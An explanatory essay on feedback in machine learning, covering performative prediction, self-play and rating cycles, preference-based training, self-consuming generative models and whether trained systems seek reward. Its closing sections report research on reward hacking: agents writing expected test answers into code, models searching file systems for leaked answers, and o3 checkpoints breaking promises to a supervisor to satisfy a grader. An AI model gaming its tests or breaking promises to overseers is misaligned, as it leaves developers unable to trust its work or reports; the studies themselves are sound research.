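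*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) plots the risk of every model on the data each model produces when deployed. The stable model is the lowest point on the line for its own data, and the optimal model is the lowest point on the diagonal, where each model is tested on its own data. The plot becomes a pairwise invasibility plot if each point is marked with a plus when the candidate has a lower risk than the deployed model on the deployed model's data. The new plot no longer shows the optimum, because each point on the diagonal compares a model with itself and the difference in risk is always zero.

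### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough. Their theorem uses three constants:

- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The theorem measures this movement by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
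- The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss (with respect to θ) can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- The curvature, γ, is the least that this slope changes when θ moves by one unit.

Suppose two deployed models differ by a distance d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the risk differ by at most εβd. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the two minima can lie at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If

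εβ/γ < 1,

retraining therefore brings any two models closer together. There is exactly one stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least the factor εβ/γ in each round. In the coin example β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε lies between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.3, each round removes 70 percent of the remaining distance.

Beyond the threshold, retraining can overshoot. With μ = 0.1 and ε = −1.5, the stable model is 0.04, but retraining from 0 gives 0.1, −0.05, 0.175 and −0.163, each further from 0.04 than the one before. If the learner moves only halfway to the best model each time, the sequence begins 0.05, 0.0375, 0.0406 and converges to 0.04. Small mutations would also reach 0.04, because selection always favours small changes towards it.

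Smaller steps do not solve the problem in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when a model has many parameters, finding even an approximately stable one beyond the threshold can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. Efficient methods exist if εβ/γ exceeds 1 by very little compared with the required precision.

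### Convergence without a ranking

A process can converge even though no fixed score ranks the candidates. In the coin example with μ = 0.1 and ε = −0.5 (the derivation is ours), retraining replaces θ with 0.1 − 0.5θ. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.075, and converges to about 0.067. But the ranking of the models 0 and 0.15 depends on which one is deployed. Deploying 0 produces data best fit by 0.1, so 0.15 predicts better than 0. Deploying 0.15 produces data best fit by 0.025, so 0 predicts better.

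| | Risk of model 0 | Risk of model 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| On the data from model 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2425 |
| On the data from model 0.15 | 0.2500 | 0.2650 |

Each model beats the other on the data that the other produces. Antisymmetry therefore fails, and no fixed score can rank the two models.

The general formula shows how special a ranking is. In the coin example, the advantage of a candidate θ over a deployed model φ, measured on the data from φ, is

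(θ − φ)[2μ − (1 − 2ε)φ − θ].

On a pairwise invasibility plot, the second line of zero advantage has a slope of −(1 − 2ε). Antisymmetry requires a slope of −1, so it holds only if ε is zero. With self-fulfilling predictions, antisymmetry fails the other way, because some pairs of models exclude each other. For example, when ε = 0.3, each of the models 0.1 and 0.2 has the lower risk on the data it produces. Retraining still converges to a single model in both cases, because the theorem limits how strongly the data respond to the model but does not require their effect to be monotone.

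### Mixtures of models

If the learner could deploy only 0 or 0.15, retraining with ε = −0.5 would alternate between them forever. Deploying each model part of the time is the learner's equivalent of coexistence. If it deploys 0.15 one-third of the time and 0 the rest, both models have the same risk, 0.25, on the combined data.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that online algorithms with *no regret*, a large class, always yield an approximately stable mixture of models, however the data respond. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over many rounds becomes as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The learner forms the mixture by choosing at random among all the models it has deployed. No regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data already collected. Each data point came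 from the model in use at the time, so new data from the mixture differ from these only by chance, and no single model would do much better on them either.

The result covers cases where no single stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Retraining on all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. These forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the performative optimum.

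Such abrupt responses are realistic because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin, where schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

However, the algorithms they use to apply their theorem need convex losses, which large neural networks do not have. A stable mixture, like a single stable model, can also have high risk.

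### Aiming at the optimum

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst one available. The coin example has the same form as the paper's example if μ = 0, so that x carries no information of its own. With ε = 0.8, the model θ = 0.5 predicts every outcome with certainty and is right 90 percent of the time, because people largely fulfil its predictions. Its performative risk is 0.10. Repeated retraining changes θ to 0.4, then 0.32, and eventually brings it close to 0. The stable model, θ = 0, predicts 50 percent for everyone and has a risk of 0.25, higher than any other model.

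The convergence theorem applies throughout this decline, since 0.8 is below 1. In the version by Miller and colleagues, where the parameters can take larger values, the gap between the stable and the optimal model can be arbitrarily large. This happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. If ε is at most γ/(2β) and the data meet a further condition, the performative risk is convex, so a learner can find the optimum by repeatedly moving to models with lower performative risk.

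Unlike mutation and selection, a learner can also predict how the data will respond. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the response from several deployments and then calculating the optimum. In the coin example with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the chance when x = 1 is 0.6 after deploying the model 0 and 0.63 after deploying 0.1. From these two numbers, the learner can work out μ and ε, and then calculate the optimum of 0.25 before deploying it.

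This method depends on knowing the form of the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that assuming the wrong form causes an error that more data cannot remove, although when data are scarce the method can still be better than exploring without an assumed form. Exploration is made easier because each deployment reveals a whole distribution on which the learner can evaluate every other model, leaving only the shift in the data unknown. But confirming that a model is optimal is hard. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that it requires comparing the model with every other model on the data each would produce, whereas a single round of retraining can show whether a model is stable.

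Feedback also makes it harder to learn from a sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until it is applied to new people. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) begins to work out which classification problems remain learnable when the chances of each outcome shift linearly with the model's output, as in the coin example.

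Another difference from evolution is that the learner can compare models by their performative risk and try to minimize it. Invasion fitness can't be used to rank residents in this way, because every resident has zero fitness in its own environment. A newly deployed model, unlike a rare mutant, also usually replaces its predecessor everywhere at once and can be very different from it.

A trial on a small share of users is closer to an invasion, but only if people respond to the model that most of them face, as loan applicants do when they learn a bank's general rules. In the coin example, each outcome depends on the prediction for that individual, so outcomes in the trial respond to the new model, and the trial compares the two models' performative risks.

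### Several learners and changing users

Many learners may share one population. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) gives the example of two banks that set lending thresholds and interest rates. Customers choose between the banks, so each bank's data depend on both banks' thresholds and rates.

Two learners can destabilize each other even if each would be stable alone. Suppose both predict the coin with μ = 0.1, and each prediction affects the outcome with strength −0.6, so retraining would converge if only one of them made predictions. If both start at 0 and retrain at the same time, their predictions both go to 0.1, −0.02, 0.124 and −0.049, moving further from the stable value of 0.045. If they take turns retraining, they converge to it.

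In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners who predict the same outcome. They prove that cautious updates can lead to a stable and optimal state, while large updates can cause instability and even chaos. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) analyzes any number of learners retraining simultaneously, with a separate coefficient for how much each learner's model disturbs the training of each of the others.

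Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium among learners. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could do better by switching models, even accounting for how the switch would change the data. Repeated retraining finds a performatively stable equilibrium under mild assumptions, but finding a Nash equilibrium efficiently requires stronger ones. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to several learners.

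Competition can also weaken the feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, this power is greatest for a monopoly and falls to zero when two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) comes closest to linking performative prediction directly to evolution, but in its model the users evolve rather than the predictors. Groups that receive more accurate predictions grow, and the learner retrains on the new mix of users. If the learner trains only once, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually takes over. If it keeps retraining and always finds the best classifier, coexistence between groups is possible but unstable.

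Suppose one classifier is right for 90 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and another is right for 60 percent of A and 90 percent of B. The learner chooses the classifier that is more accurate for the larger group, and that group then grows further. Neither group can invade when rare, so this contest also violates antisymmetry. Saig and Rosenfeld show that limited data or computing power can make coexistence stable, for instance because a learner has to guard against overfitting.

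### Measuring the response

Most of this work is mathematical, but some researchers have measured how predictions and rankings affect behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged search results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They combine this figure with assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from to estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic. The experiment measured how much rankings can steer people, but not what happens when a system retrains on the resulting clicks.

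*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) follows more of the loop in a large randomized experiment on a platform. A temporary campaign for a social good changed users' behavior, and the recommender system learned from that behavior. The platform became more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. The system also changed what it showed users, which helps distinguish this explanation from simple persuasion or novelty.

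Researchers often cannot detect such effects from ordinary records. If a model's prediction is a fixed, continuous function of a person's features, it is hard to tell whether the features or the prediction influenced the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that using predictions that are randomized or take only a few distinct values can solve this problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that researchers can run before they have a model to deploy. They assign predictions to people at random and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ significantly between predictions, the predictions have an effect. To find out whether retraining would converge, researchers also have to measure how strongly the data respond to changes in the model.

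## Feedback in machine learning training: when one score ranks all candidates

Feedback can also arise during training, before a model is deployed. Training repeatedly replaces the current model X with a candidate Y that does better by some measure, much as selection replaces a resident with a mutant. If a score fixed in advance determines whether Y beats X, that score is an optimization principle. If the result depends on which model is current, there may be no such score.

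The comparisons with evolution that follow are ours. The machine learning papers mostly draw on game theory and the theory of voting instead.

### Fixed data and fixed environments

In supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, and its loss L is its average error on them. Candidate Y beats X exactly when L(Y) is below L(X), so −L ranks all candidates under any constraint, such as a limit on the size of the model. The current model only affects which candidates are tried next. Because training changes the model in small steps, it can stop at a local minimum, just as small mutations can leave a population on a local peak of ψ. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, so a worse candidate sometimes replaces a better one. This resembles drift in a finite population, and it is not feedback.

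Reinforcement learning seems different, because the model (a *policy*) chooses actions and so affects which data it receives. Suppose a robot can turn left and collect one coin, or turn right and choose between two doors. There is nothing behind the first door and three coins behind the second. The current policy turns left, but would open the first door if it turned right. Its data therefore contain nothing about the doors, and a learner that changes one decision at a time finds no improvement.

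Yet the policy that turns right and opens the second door collects three coins, whichever policy came before it. The *expected return*, the average total reward a policy collects, therefore ranks all policies as long as the environment is fixed. In a fixed environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. The ranking does not depend on the current policy, although the current policy affects which better policies the learner discovers.

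A policy's return, like the performative risk in the previous section, depends only on the data that the candidate itself generates. A mutant's invasion fitness, by contrast, depends on the type it would replace. The return stops ranking policies if the environment contains an opponent that changes along with the policy.

### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against its current version, so the resident model is the environment. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes such games with a function φ(v, w) that is positive if program v tends to beat program w. One side's gain is the other's loss, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v) and sign antisymmetry holds automatically. Two programs therefore cannot each beat the other, whereas two biological types can each invade the other. This means that a ranking of programs can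 be ruled out only if transitivity fails.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *transitive* if there is a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games* (2019) calls a game *cyclic* if every program's wins and losses average out to zero over all opponents. It proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is the difference between the two programs' ratings, where the rating f(v) is the average result of v against all opponents. The cyclic part is the remainder. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this split is unique and applies it to preferences about language models.

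The difference f(Y) − f(X) has the same form as ψ(Y) − ψ(X), but ψ only has to predict which program wins. A game can therefore have a cyclic part and still have a ranking. The table shows two games between programs A, B and C.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's win rate against A | 65% | 90% |
| C's win rate against B | 65% | 90% |
| C's win rate against A | 65% | 40% |

If φ is the win rate minus one-half, the ratings are −0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C in both games. The cyclic part favors B over A, C over B and A over C, by 0.05 in game 1 and by 0.3 in game 2. In game 1, the cyclic part is too small to change any winner, so C ranks above B and B above A. In game 2, it is large enough that A beats C, which creates a cycle.

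Ratings can also misrank players when there are no cycles, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed for the Elo system in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Elo, which is used in chess, assumes that player i beats player j with probability σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where u is a player's rating and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose player 1 beats each of two others 55 percent of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95 percent of the time. The correct ranking is 1, 2, 3. But Elo gives player 2 the highest rating, because player 2 has an average win rate of 70 percent, compared with 55 percent for player 1.

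If the Elo formula does hold, improvements remain easy to detect in self-play, unlike in training against a fixed opponent, because self-play always supplies an equal opponent. Against an equal opponent, gaining one point raises a program's win rate from 50 to 73 percent. A program rated 6 points above its opponent wins 99.75 percent of games, and another point adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

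In a cyclic game, however, a program can keep beating its predecessor without becoming stronger overall. Balduzzi and colleagues instead trained programs against mixtures of earlier ones, and these programs clearly outperformed those trained by self-play in two games with strong cycles.

### Cycles in real games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that many familiar games contain enormous cycles. The proof uses strategies that signal their identity through their early moves, then deliberately win or lose depending on the opponent. In tic-tac-toe, 47 such strategies can be built with any pattern of wins and losses against each other. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. An optimization principle has to work for any set of possible strategies, so there is none for the whole of Go, even though no sensible player would use the strategies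 in this cycle.

To compare ordinary strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for most of the games they studied, using search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They then looked for a mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and small at both ends, giving the shape of a spinning top. Cycles are therefore common among mediocre players and rare among the best. The published results for Go come from a 3×3 board, so they are weak evidence about the full game.

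The team also simulated learning in populations of different sizes, at each step replacing the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed between games, learning reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. A population of one was enough in an artificial game that followed the Elo formula, while no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

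Bertrand and colleagues analyzed more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong human players and 1.7 million human games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and found that chess was more transitive. So at the level of strong chess players, self-play probably comes close to improving along a fixed scale, but developers can't assume this for every game.

### Preferences between answers

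Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward that predicts their choices, then trains the chatbot to maximize that reward. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer y has a reward r(y) and raters prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is again the Elo formula. If the model holds, the reward gives a single ranking of all answers, regardless of which answers raters compare them with.

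Suppose instead that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. No reward can represent this cycle, yet it can arise without any individual rater being inconsistent. For example, these percentages result if 60 percent of raters divide equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the others choose at random.

A developer can still fit a reward to such data, but Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward then depends on how often the model currently gives each answer. In our example, suppose the model answers A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. The best-fitting rewards are 0.28 for C, 0 for A and −0.28 for B. C gets the highest reward because most raters prefer it to A, the most common answer, even though most raters prefer B to C.

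Training on this reward makes C more common. If the developer then collects new comparisons and refits the reward, B ranks first, and in the round after that, A does. The reward ranks all answers within each round, but the ranking changes between rounds as the model changes. This kind of environmental feedback rules out an optimization principle.

### Equilibrium instead of a maximum

Munos and colleagues therefore proposed looking for a policy that no other policy beats, which is a Nash equilibrium between two copies of the model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the voting theory term *minimax winner*. In the 60 percent cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer one-third of the time, and every alternative wins exactly half of its comparisons against it. A policy that always answers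 A would lose 60 percent of its comparisons with one that always answers C.

Such a policy always exists, and self-play can find it. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, the model produces several answers and receives a reward for each one equal to the share of the others that it beats. The individual policies may keep cycling, but their average approaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues compare the model's answers with those of a mixture of the current and the initial model. Their policy converges without averaging to the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes departures from the initial model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers another algorithm for language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

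An equilibrium does not give each answer a fixed score. If the developer bans C, the equilibrium is always to answer A. If the developer bans A, it is always to answer B, and if the developer bans B, it is always to answer C. No fixed scores could produce all three results, so the developer has to find the equilibrium again whenever the constraints change.

### Cycles between policies

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for answers, whole policies can beat one another in a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example based on dice, where the higher number always wins. We replaced that rule with the Bradley–Terry formula and used the numbers as rewards. Each policy gives three answers equally often.

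| Policy | Rewards of its answers | Average reward | Win rate against the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 and 9 | 5 | 50.3% against policy 2 |
| 2 | 1, 6 and 8 | 5 | 53.0% against policy 3 |
| 3 | 3, 5 and 7 | 5 | 53.0% against policy 1 |

All three policies have the same average reward. A developer who maximizes average reward is using a fixed score, but one who replaces the current model whenever a new one wins more of the comparisons between the two could end up back at a model that was already replaced.

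The two criteria can also rank two policies in opposite orders. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time has an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third answer has a lower average, 0.69, but wins 50.5 percent of comparisons with the mixed policy. The mixed policy's higher average comes from the second answer's large reward, but a win rate counts only how often an answer wins.

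The disagreement disappears if the developer can choose any policy, because always giving the second answer is then best by both criteria. It matters when something restricts the choice, such as a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

### How consistent are judges?

Swamy and colleagues cite Kenneth May, who reported in 1954 that he had asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The group preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. Seventeen of the students had cyclic preferences individually. The experiment shows that such cycles occur, but not how often raters produce them when they compare a chatbot's answers.

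Developers now often use language models to compare answers, so researchers have more recently measured how often these AI judges are intransitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, depending on the chatbots, with the highest rate when all three were similar in quality. The rate for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21 to 23 percent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8 percent for a small Llama 3 model.

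Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for a judge choosing at random. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate often leaves a document with at least one cycle. This happened for 33 to 50 percent of documents on coherence, and for up to 67 percent on other criteria. Often, therefore, no strict ranking of the summaries fits all of a judge's comparisons, even when the judge is fairly consistent.

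Many of these cycles seem to come from near-ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistency occurs mostly in close pairs, and cites a study from the same year that attributed 85 to 90 percent of transitivity violations to ties. Gupta and Kumar found that reversing a few verdicts to remove the cycles did not bring the rankings closer to those of human raters. Other cycles may have a structure that near-ties lack. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains them as a mixture of several consistent rankings within one model, like the mixture of raters in the example above. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes methods for separating a judge's overall ranking from its local cycles.

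Averaging over many prompts removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots by their win rates over all instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycles. But the ranking still depended on which chatbot the others were compared against. Comparing every chatbot with every other brought the ranking closer to one based on human votes.

AI judges can violate antisymmetry too, because swapping the order of two answers sometimes reverses the verdict. If a judge favors the answer shown first and a developer always shows the new candidate's answer first, each of two models can replace the other. Xu and colleagues avoided this by averaging over both orders.

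These results come mostly from older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges. The study that *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites also found that more capable judges are not always more consistent.

### Training on filtered outputs

Some models learn from their own outputs after people select the best ones. Image generators, for example, often show a user four pictures, and the pictures that users choose end up in later training data. In evolutionary terms, the outputs are the competing types, and the model is the population they make up.

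Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed this process. Users see K outputs and choose one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a fixed reward. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs. If K is very large, the share p(x) of each output x becomes

p(x) e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r).

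This is the equation for selection among clones with constant relative fitness e^r. Suppose half of the outputs have e^r = 3 and the others have e^r = 1. The share of the better kind rises from 50 to 75 to 90 percent, and the average of e^r from 2 to 2.5 to 2.8. Each increase equals the variance of e^r divided by its average, as in Fisher's fundamental theorem. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average rises by at least

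[(K − 1)/K] × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r).

The reward r is therefore an optimization principle for outputs. In the end, only outputs with the highest reward remain, so the model loses its diversity. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly, and that the reward is bounded and never changes. The reward can also be poor, and in experiments with small images, Ferbach and colleagues found that the process amplified the reward's biases.

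Adding real data in every round limits this collapse. In the example above, if half of the training data always come from the original distribution, the share of the better kind settles at 68 percent. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r still ends up higher than at the start.

### Several filters and changing filters

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) relaxes the assumption of one fixed reward. It lets raters differ, but treats the differences as independent noise added to each output's reward. The process still converges, but without real data, a tiny change in the reward can completely change the endpoint. For instance, if two outputs have equal rewards, slightly raising one's reward eventually lets it take over. A large enough share of fixed reference data makes the endpoint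 stable.

Independent noise leaves out a more serious kind of disagreement. Suppose users choose between two outputs at a time, with the 60 percent cycle among A, B and C. The share of A is then multiplied in each round by

1 + 0.2 × (share of B − share of C).

The formulas for B and C follow the same pattern. If A, B and C start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, their shares after one round are 51, 28.2 and 20.8 percent. A grows at the expense of B, then C at the expense of A, and then B at the expense of C. The product of the three shares falls in every round, so the swings widen. Filtering by users therefore raises a fixed reward only if their combined preferences have no such cycle.

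Two successive filters can still produce one ranking. If a model's owner and its users both choose from large pools, with fixed rewards r₁ and r₂, the sum r₁ + r₂ ranks the outputs. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study this two-stage process in general. Depending on how closely the owner and users agree, the model collapses onto a consensus, settles on a compromise, or ends in an outcome that treats them unequally. They also prove that no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence, and be independent of its starting point.

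Several models may also learn from one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that stronger filtering then does not necessarily bring a model closer to its own users' preferences, because the preferences of other models' users also influence it. Some users may also choose bad outputs on purpose. In the experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from such users.

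If the filter changes along with the model, a fixed ranking of outputs may no longer exist. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes adapt to what they see. When training uses only filtered outputs, any output can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' tastes. Either of two outputs can therefore exclude the other, depending on the starting point, which violates antisymmetry. If training also includes fixed reference data, it reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point.

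An automatic filter can steer training toward a fixed target. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering by a verifier leads to whatever the verifier treats as correct, including its biases. This gives training a stable direction only while the verifier stays the same. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes an AI judge that developers repeatedly retrained on its own verdicts. Its criticisms seemed reasonable in each round, but it accepted fewer and fewer outputs until it rejected nearly all of them.

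## From a training process to the trained system

A score that ranks all candidates in training tells us which candidate replaces which, but not what the winner does once training is over. Someone who says that an AI system "maximizes" something may be making any of three claims:

- The training process climbed a fixed score.
- The system is a best response to the conditions it created.
- The system itself pursues something, meaning that it changes its actions when different actions would achieve that thing.

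The first two claims match the first two senses of "maximizing" in our earlier table, and neither implies the third. In the boom-and-bust model, evolution maximizes ln(a)/b, but the organisms need not pursue that quantity or anything else. A system can also pursue something other than its training score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

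The stable forecaster in the section on performative prediction is a best response to its own data, but it is only the number 0.143, which stays the same until someone retrains it.

Conversely, a system can pursue a stable goal even if its training had no fixed score. Suppose three game-playing programs search for winning moves by different methods, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Self-play could cycle through them forever, even though all three pursue the same goal of winning.

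### How reward changes a system

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, called a policy-gradient method, the system chooses action a in situation s with probability π(a|s) and receives a reward R. Training then changes the system's parameters by

ηR ∇ ln π(a|s),

where η is a small constant and the gradient, ∇ ln π(a|s), is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Reward only scales the step. The system need not receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way.

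*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes a system without automatically becoming its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. If the robot later learns about the button, it will not have been rewarded for trying to get it pressed. A robot that pursues clean rooms also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

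Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not show that training will produce systems that seek reward, because evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce organisms that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. For example, if the target is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

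Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they require the learner to explore thoroughly. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The essay covers only policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for reward, does maximize it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an internet forum question, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument shows that selection for reward does not by itself prove that a system seeks reward, but it does not establish how often training produces reward-seeking systems.

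### Why training might produce reward-seekers

Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. Language models are different because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed this case.

Errors in grading can then favor systems that seek reward. Suppose the grader rewards what the developer intended in 95 percent of tasks and something else in the rest. A system that follows the developer's intention earns the reward 95 percent of the time, while one that does whatever the grader rewards always earns it. If each round of training multiplies a tendency's share by its success rate, the tendency to seek reward grows from 1 percent to half in about 90 rounds.

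If the grader never makes mistakes, both tendencies earn the same reward. Turner concludes from such ties that selection gives reward-seekers no advantage. Højmark and colleagues instead conclude that reward-seeking may be hard to train away once it has appeared. They also expect more training to make it more common, because working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that succeeds on many tasks.

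*Physics of RL* also starts from the idea that patterns of thought correlated with high reward grow during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the argument to motivations similar to reward-seeking, which it considers at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. For example, a system might pursue whatever makes developers keep it.

### Systems that game their grading

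Many recent systems exploit flaws in how developers grade them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected test answers into their code, sometimes while citing instructions not to. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), language models trained in four games with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

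However, cheating does not show that a system pursues reward. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them, first in the project's history and eventually across the whole file system. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. Their persistence fits that explanation, but a system that pursued reward might also search if it did not know the answers were unavailable.

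In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that cheats without considering what the grader rewards, because it has simply learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". A model that always considers what the grader rewards can still behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

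To tell these cases apart, the researchers taught two copies of the same model different things about its grader by training them on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that turned out to be necessary for the task. The table shows how often two checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise.

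| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The comparison needs both copies because documents about honesty can make a model more honest regardless of what they say about the grader. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Taking the difference between the copies removes this shared effect.

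Similarly, when making harmless choices of coding style, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership during training. On one style choice, the difference was 86 points in a separate model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a system's behavior depend on what it has learned about its grader. It fits poorly with Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. But the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run without safety training. The method also cannot distinguish a system that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without completing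 the task to completing the task without reward, and the test did not offer that choice.

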